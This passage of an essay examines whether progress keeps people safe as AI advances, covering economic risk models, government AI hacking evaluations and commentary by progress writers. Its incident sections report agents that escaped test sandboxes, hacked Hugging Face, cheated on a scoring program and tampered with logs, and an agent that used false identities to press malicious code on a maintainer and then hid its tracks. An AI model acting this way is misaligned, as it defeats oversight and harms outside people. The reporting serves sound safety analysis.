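| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to well-being. Jones's measure of well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's, so it is 6 now and can never rise above 7. Without other growth, reaching the maximum at once would justify at most a one-in-seven (14%) risk of catastrophe. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain. After discounting, that growth is worth half of what infinite consumption would add, so the acceptable risk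 falls to 7%.

Longer life has no such ceiling, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If he also gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because enormous numbers of future people would enjoy the longer lives. Many readers will see that result as a reason to doubt this method of adding up welfare. If AI does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future instead lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2.

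Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out safety research, and adds that it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk is as low as it can get. His figures suggest that about 0.5% of the population would die because of a one-year delay, since people would go without the lower death rate for that year. Counting deaths alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points.

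### Spending on survival

Jones returned to safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). American estimates, based on what people pay to avoid small risks, value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than US GDP per person. How much to spend then depends on how much risk the money removes.

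Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, reported Jones's results in *The economics of human extinction*, his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury. Under some assumptions, Jones found that spending 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. His main estimate, which also gave future generations no weight, was above 8%. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion. Jones compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths.

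Leigh asks whether institutions are good at "steering progress toward resilience rather than ruin". He accepts that growth has usually made people safer, but he thinks the hazard now depends on whether the stock of defensive capacity keeps pace with the stock of dangerous capability, which he thinks markets build up too quickly.

He gives five reasons. Future people have the most at stake, but they cannot vote or pay anyone to protect them. Each country benefits from other countries' precautions, so it hopes they will pay for them. Companies keep much of the profit from a more powerful product, while the benefits of safety research go largely to rivals and the public. Nobody has a long record to calculate the risk from, so governments may underestimate it. Finally, voters rarely reward a politician for a disaster that didn't happen.

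Leigh wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate, and to invest in what he calls survival capital, meaning the institutions, monitoring, spare capacity and international agreements that make irreversible collapse less likely. He says a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much worse bargain than would appear from the national accounts.

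Jones's measure of well-being allows a rough test of that remark. If γ is 2, permanently doubling consumption raises well-being from 6 to 6.5. If people discount the future at 2% a year, this gain makes up for a doubled hazard rate only if the initial rate was below about 0.18% a year. That is almost exactly Ord's figure, so on these assumptions the higher consumption would roughly offset the added risk.

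Leigh's five reasons make it likely that societies spend too little on protection, but he doesn't estimate how much faster dangerous capability is growing than defence. Without one, his lecture cannot show whether the hazard rate is rising or falling today.

### One planner, safety for sale and no race

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model chooses policy for the whole world, and they say their result may weaken or even reverse if real policy is bad enough. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk even by ordinary cost–benefit standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, because growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

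People would also disagree about what a good planner should do. With Jones's figures and γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and would accept the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years' consumption and would refuse even at 1%. Wealthy countries deciding alone may therefore refuse a gamble that many poorer people would take. A company may also take a gamble that the people it endangers would refuse.

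The planner might also lose control. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose goals become fixed before anyone realizes that rising consumption increases the danger. Such an AI might never adopt the safety measures, however rich the world became.

The planner can also buy protection at a known price, whereas nobody knows the price of making AI safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building better AI and safety research. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, an AI company working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way.

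A regulator then promises that the hazard rate will stay at about 1% a month and that the work will take at most 12 months longer than at full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake the company. Without protection, the final system's hazard rate would be 57 times the promised rate, so safety research must halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this would take about 17 months even if all the computing power went to safety. The company has at most 30 months, so it can meet both conditions only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

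If safety research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, the company can do most of it first and then build the new systems with a smaller share of its growing computing power. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. Slowing down without doing more safety research would make things worse in Gan's model, because the company would run existing systems for longer and still face the same risk from each advance.

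The models in Jones and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't include a race between companies or countries. In these models, people become more cautious as they grow richer because extra consumption matters less to them. But a government that fears conquest, or a company that fears losing its market, wants to stay ahead of its rival, and becoming richer doesn't weaken that motive. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding to their nuclear arsenals for decades while both grew richer.

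Gan represents the rival only as a deadline, but moving that deadline changes how productive safety research must be. If the rival were six months behind instead of twelve, the company would have 24 months, and safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as Gan assumes. If an agreement gave both sides another year, the company would have 42 months, and 41% would be enough.

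## AI that finds flaws in software

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones, and Gan all had to guess how fast danger grows compared with protection. In computer security, people have begun to measure both. AI systems can now search programs for flaws that let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. This helps programmers correct the flaws but also helps criminals use them to break in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI built for defence may therefore speed up attacks as well.

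An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it immediately. Defenders have to write, test and publish a fix, and then every organization that runs the program has to install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who delays installing it in more danger than before.

The legal scholar Peter Swire argues that openness about software helps defenders more than hackers, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Flaws are hard to keep secret, and disclosing them prompts programmers to fix them. Armies have less reason to be open, because they would learn little by publishing the locations of their land mines.

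### How more investment could favour defenders

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, asked how the offence–defence balance changes when both sides invest more. For computer security, according to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

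When attackers and software makers become equally better at finding flaws, attackers can gain at first and later lose that gain. In an invented example, a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and the program's makers search for them separately with equal skill. The attacker can use any flaw that he has found and the makers have not. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has ten, of which the makers have on average found one, so he can use nine. If each finds half, he can use 25 on average, and if each finds 90%, he can use nine.

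| Share of the 100 flaws that each side finds | Flaws usable against an organization that installs every fix | Against one that installs half | Against one that installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 99 |

The advantage shifts to the defender only in the second column. An organization that installs half the fixes becomes less safe as the search for flaws improves, and one that installs none becomes even less safe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the same objection, that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

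Even the second column is less comforting than it looks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the makers missed. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, so the total does not stay at 100.

The example assumes that the two sides find different flaws by chance. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same ones, and whoever searches first has a large advantage. This is the main argument for giving defenders a new model before anyone else.

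Garfinkel and Dafoe did not think the pattern held for every technology. Missiles probably favour the attacker, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) objects, more practically, that working out which side is ahead is not very useful, since the goal either way is to help defenders. That is sensible advice for a government, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether technology is making people safer.

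### What AI models can do on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests use a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

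AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. However, the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

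AISI also measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more and that the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tests can hardly measure further progress.

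These ranges had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore spent five months building a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

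On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy simulation in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours.

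Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several warnings that AISI attached to this result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A mistake in its configuration also let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team.

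*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI-testing company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion about the older model, GPT-6 Astra. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It also scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, 52% against 51%. An intruder in a real company would need that skill, which Zero Energy did not test.

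The results are better evidence of how fast the models are improving than of the danger to a well-run company today. In April the best model completed its attack on an undefended network in fewer than a third of its attempts. By December two models succeeded every time against a much better-protected network, although the configuration mistake helped them by an unknown amount.

### Finding and installing fixes first

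Defenders have also had successes. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not known about. The average cost was about $150 per task. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used AI models to look for mistakes in the configuration of its own research platform.

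Some developers also give defenders early or special access. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This version lacks the filters in Anthropic's public model, because filters that block attacks also tend to block people testing defences. Programmes like this help most with popular software, since one fix from its makers can protect millions of customers. They do less for a small hospital that has not installed last year's fixes.

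The head start ends when a similar model becomes available to everyone. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on separate hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

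Four to seven months is little time to protect everyone. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to install fixes for half of the flaws that criminals were already using, and that 8% of these flaws were still open after a year.

The 55 days it takes to patch half the affected systems start only after someone has found the flaw and written the fix. If that takes two months, organizations have about 60 days left in the shorter, four-month case, and nearly half the systems would still be unpatched when the open-weight model arrived. In the longer case they have about 150 days, which would leave roughly 15% unpatched if patching continued at the same rate, and probably more, since the slowest organizations take far longer than the rest. Verizon's figures are for the most urgent flaws, and ordinary ones probably wait longer.

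In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. The NCSC now wants organizations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing fixes that fast is also risky, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, because it leaves little time to test them on a few machines first.

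The gap could also widen again. AISI said its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model and that its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model equal to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

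Price matters as well as ability. A full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attack happened that no person wanted, although people who make offence–defence arguments usually assume that someone wants to attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally on a set of problems called ExploitGym. For the tests, it had reduced the models' safeguards and was running the models as agents, which work through many steps on their own. The agents ran in separate environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

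Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had not released.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), uses a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's ordinary defences had therefore caught part of the intrusion before OpenAI, which was responsible for it, got in touch.

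Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

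Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with its logs. Accounts differ on why they broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own investigation, wrote that they were looking for test answers in the company's data. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. In both accounts the break-in was a means of passing a test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

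The damage seems to have been limited. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services besides the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the investigators' evidence had gaps. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) noted, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Unlike a toaster tested at Underwriters' Laboratories, an AI system may be able to alter the record of its own test.

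Smaller failures came before the break-in. The behaviour behind it had appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. The progress writers' argument relies on people learning from small accidents before large ones happen, but OpenAI did not learn from these in time.

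OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out the company's response: tighter limits on network access, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to their training and a central team for handling incidents. According to the report, the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable protection but had not applied it to its riskiest work.

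### The maintainer who refused the code

A few days later AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Within an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. Looking back, they found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organizations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst of them. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

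Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. But a few agents behaved this way even when they had correct instructions.

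People have used the same trick. Between 2021 and 2024, someone calling himself Jia Tan won the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small program in most versions of the Linux operating system, and then hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, caught it early because logging in to his computer took half a second longer than usual. That attack took a person more than two years, but an AI agent could make weaker attempts on thousands of projects at once, and stopping each one would depend on a volunteer being alert that day. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

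AISI has since tightened control of internet access, started to monitor tests as they run, and kept the internet off for Zero Energy. Newer models still behave this way. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, as the XZ Utils attack would have done.

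The incidents at OpenAI and AISI both began as safety tests, which companies and governments run to learn how dangerous a model is before its release. Such work can itself create risk, as it can in laboratories that study dangerous viruses to develop vaccines. An AI test is easier to isolate than a virus because its operators can disconnect the machines, as AISI did after July.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

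Officials have started to report attacks that use AI. Recent targets include the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some online services of the department, which pays benefits and state pensions, were down for days.

The best British figures do not yet show a wave of such attacks. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of which it judged nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The year before, it handled 429 incidents and judged 204 nationally significant. A progress writer can fairly point out that serious incidents fell while AI models were improving at the fastest rate AISI had measured. But the fall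 may partly reflect a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents, and the count ended just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The NCSC expects the number to rise. In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented increase in the coming months, and the centre told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on essential infrastructure within two years. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Horne blamed weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for decades while "doing tech on the cheap", which he said attackers could now find on a far larger scale. He did not think AI had created new kinds of attack.

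If Horne is right, the remedies are mostly known and affordable, which supports the safety claim. Software flaws, unlike Bostrom's easily made bomb, can also be removed, and victims of the incidents so far could restore their systems. But the remedies were just as well known ten years ago, and many organizations did not pay for them. An old network that was safe enough when few criminals had time to examine it becomes dangerous when a search costs a few dollars, even if nobody changes the network. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis describes weaknesses of this kind, which build up unnoticed until something exposes many of them at once.

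An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That prediction is a personal judgment, and AISI's incident had already provided another warning by the time the post appeared. The underlying worry, that more capable agents might leave fewer traces, is harder to dismiss. Investigators could reconstruct the July events because the agents wrote so much down, and Hugging Face and the maintainer noticed what was happening. In Irregular's tests, however, the newer model was no better at evading detection than the one before it.

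## What progress writers say about AI

The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a chance to learn from an accident that did little lasting damage. Progress writers disagree about whether AI will keep offering such chances, and so about whether the long record of growing safety applies to advanced AI. Some think it does, and that alarm is the greater danger. Others expect safety to keep improving only if enough people work on it. Still others fear that AI will create dangers faster than markets and governments can respond.

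The progress movement has no official position on AI, and there appears to be no survey of how common each view is within it. Most of the best-known statements date from before July 2026, so the writers had not yet seen AI agents break into another company.

### Alarm as the greater danger

In the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. He called the alarm about it a moral panic, a contagious fear that something new will destroy society, and said that electric light, cars, radio and the internet had each set one off. He granted that many new technologies had done harm, often the same ones that did great good. He thought a moral panic could begin with a reasonable concern but made that concern harder to deal with.

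According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), Andreessen called the idea that an AI system would ever decide to kill everyone "a profound category error", because AI has not evolved through a struggle for survival as animals have. He also objected that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. He took misuse by criminals more seriously, but argued that most such uses are already illegal and that defenders can use AI too.

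Andreessen's point about evolution does not settle much, because a system can pursue a goal without being alive. OpenAI's agents never had to struggle for survival, yet they broke into a company to pass a test. Andreessen could fairly reply that people gave the agents their task and that the agents did not try to hurt anyone. But people can control such a system only if they notice what it is doing, and OpenAI was late to notice what its agents were doing.

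His list of panics also leaves out the warnings that proved right. Doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, but American drivers could still buy it in the early 1990s. A list of false alarms shows that people often exaggerate dangers, but it doesn't help anyone tell an exaggerated warning from an accurate one.

SiliconANGLE (2023) describes another of Andreessen's arguments, which compares the campaign for AI restrictions to Prohibition. Preachers wanted to ban alcohol on principle, and bootleggers supported the ban because they made money from it. Andreessen saw the same alliance in AI, between sincere campaigners and people who would profit from restrictions. He may be right about some of them, but their motives don't show whether AI is dangerous.

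Andreessen took a harder line that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Such deaths would be a real harm of delay, but Andreessen didn't weigh them against any reduction in the risk of extinction. On Jones's figures, a small reduction would outweigh a year of such deaths.

James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, repeated the charge of panic after the July break-in. His *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (21 September 2026) responded to calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The abundance movement overlaps with the progress movement and wants to make it easier to build homes, clean energy and infrastructure. Pethokoukis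 considered the calls for a ban "inevitable" because some people on every side of politics dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy.

A general dislike of disruption is an odd explanation for the views of people in the abundance movement, who spend much of their time arguing with neighbours who oppose new building. They may think that superintelligence is more dangerous than new housing. Six days earlier, Pethokoukis had made a different argument in *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people at most mental work. A country that stops alone may give a rival the lead, but that is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to hurry, and it does not show that the winner's system would be safe.

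The economist Tyler Cowen accepts much more uncertainty than Andreessen does. In March 2023 he argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that people in rich countries had grown used to slow change, and that AI would end it. He wrote that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and thought it should not dominate people's thinking, especially when China would develop AI anyway. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

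But if radical change is so unpredictable, a safety record from a calmer period is also a poor guide to it. Cowen's argument is therefore better read as a case for accepting the risk than as a claim that progress will keep making people safer. Collier reports that people who work on AI safety sometimes ask themselves whether their principles would have led them to delay the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. She thinks this is a useful test, and it is a hard one for anyone who wants proof of safety in advance.

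Cowen has since become more impressed by AI without becoming more alarmed. In February 2025 he guessed that it would add perhaps half a percentage point a year to American economic growth, because slow-moving parts of the economy would hold back the rest. That April he wrote that he considered OpenAI's o3 to be AGI. In February 2026, after new announcements from the leading AI companies, he said that the moment would "go down as some kind of turning point" (reported in Crawford 2026). If the economy absorbs AI slowly, people will have more time to correct mistakes in how schools or law firms use it, but no more time to defend against attackers, who can use AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

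### Safety as work that people have to do

Crawford wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* for The Roots of Progress in mid-2023, at about the same time as Andreessen's essay. It was meant for readers who wanted to dismiss predictions of doom, and he shared their irritation. He described a British writer of the 1820s who hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, before any locomotive carried passengers in regular service. He thought that excessive caution had stunted nuclear power and delayed medicines, and, like Andreessen, he used the comparison with preachers and bootleggers.

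He reached a different conclusion because he counts safety among the achievements of progress, as his histories of electricity and medicine are meant to show. In his view, engineers who make AI safe will be improving AI, just as those who invented seat belts improved the car. He added that people can see the risk without believing in AI with harmful goals. If AI systems ran cargo ships, power plants and financial markets, ordinary bugs could cause disasters. A year later, an ordinary bug in CrowdStrike's software caused a widespread outage, with no AI involved.

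Crawford also argued that technologists who dismiss the risks lose credibility, and that if they offer no plan that lets AI development continue, worried people will adopt somebody else's. He feared an outcome like that of nuclear power, where regulators approved almost nothing for decades. He preferred the way the United States had handled driverless cars, which companies had introduced gradually and cautiously. This is good political advice, but a plan that reassures people may not protect them.

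In *Asterisk* in June 2024, Collier and Crawford discussed what such a plan might contain. Crawford wanted companies to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and adopt responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He also wanted society to strengthen its defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposed any new agency that had to approve AI systems before release, because he expected it to demand proof of safety that nobody could give. He rejected licences for AI chips and a worldwide system to track them, which he called draconian.

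Collier was more relaxed about regulators, and said competent ones had helped aviation. But she conceded that people who warn about a real danger cannot control how strongly others react. In the 1970s, reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and radioactive fallout grew into a movement against nuclear power. She thinks the heavy American regulation that resulted was a terrible mistake, and that people worried about AI could easily cause another.

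She also doubted whether rapid progress makes people confident. She observed that progress writers often admire the optimism of the 1950s, but electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly came from the half-century before 1930, when many people found the pace of change frightening. She suspected the later confidence came from stability. Crawford replied that he distrusted complacent optimism too, and wanted people to have the determination to solve whatever problems arise.

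By 2026 Crawford was writing about AI as a daily user. In a newsletter of 20 February, he discussed Anthropic research suggesting that powerful AI might fail incoherently, more like an industrial accident than the relentless pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated industrial accidents, but doubted that the finding would hold as models improved, because a more coherent system is also better at pursuing a wrong goal. He was as worried about that danger as before.

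The events of July were partly an ordinary industrial failure, since OpenAI had isolated its test environments poorly. Unlike in an ordinary failure, though, hundreds of agents worked for days towards a result that nobody at the company wanted.

The same newsletter included two reasons to doubt that AI can be tested as engineers test toasters, a comparison Crawford had drawn in 2024. Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was probably in a test. Crawford also reprinted, without comment, a statement by Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI. Painter wrote that "we are not prepared," that models had become so good at written tests that the tests could no longer rule out danger, and that each company feared that if it stopped, a less cautious competitor would benefit.

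Under the heading "Now is the time to improve security and institutions", Crawford then quoted a list by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Krier wanted governments and companies to protect essential infrastructure from hackers, monitor wastewater for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly. His list also included ways to identify the person or company responsible for an AI agent on the internet, better courts, new research institutes and tools that help citizens judge what they read. Both camps can easily support most of these because they would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. Krier called cybersecurity a tragedy of the commons, because everyone benefits when others take precautions and few want to pay for them.

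In an essay of 4 March 2026, Crawford described his experience with AI agents that write software. He compared them to clever graduates in their first job. When he proposed writing a specification for his first program, the agent told him that this was too much process. The program worked at first but then filled up with bugs, and he discovered that the agent had written no automated tests. He taught his agents to write tests first, review each other's changes and keep experiments away from real data. These safety practices, which human programmers had developed over decades, worked for AI too. But he had almost twenty years of experience in the technology industry, and he expected people without it to struggle. The stakes were also low, because mistakes in his to-do list harmed nobody else.

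Driverless cars fit his argument better. The February newsletter describes a child who stepped out from behind a parked car into the path of a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 miles an hour. The taxi braked and hit the child at six miles an hour, causing minor injuries, and Waymo reported the collision the same day. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles an hour, a speed at which a car carries more than five times as much energy as at six. Crawford said that only a full investigation could settle who was at fault. The record of growing safety came about through small accidents like this being reported and then independently investigated.

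### Dangers that outrun markets and institutions

Michael Nielsen doubts that this process can keep up with advanced AI. He wrote a well-known online book on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and took part in the 2015 meeting where OpenAI's founders started the company. He then stopped working on neural networks and declined to be involved further because he suspected the long-run effects might be terrible.

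Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that science has given individuals ever more power to do harm over the past four centuries, yet violence has fallen and most people have become much safer. He credits shared norms and institutions, which have increased what he calls the supply of safety. He acknowledges that this is awkward for his theory that growing individual power leads to disaster. He would probably leave the worry to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, but he thinks it would speed up science so much that someone would find a recipe for ruin before anyone was ready.

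His explanation of where safety comes from is the most useful part of his case. Markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see it. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, broke up in mid-air three times within two years of entering service in 1952. De Havilland strengthened the cabin, and other manufacturers learned from the crashes. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in the last fifty years, or by roughly 7.5% a year.

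Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread across everyone. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light, and scientists took decades to find out. Governments then agreed to phase them out. The agreement was easier to reach because DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and could expect to sell them.

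Progress writers can claim the CFC story as a success, since people solved one problem, created another and solved that too. Nielsen argues that the market handled only the first problem. Governments handled the second slowly, after scientists had shown what was wrong. Such a response requires people to agree that a threat exists. That agreement is hard to reach about AI, and some companies have a financial reason to encourage doubt.

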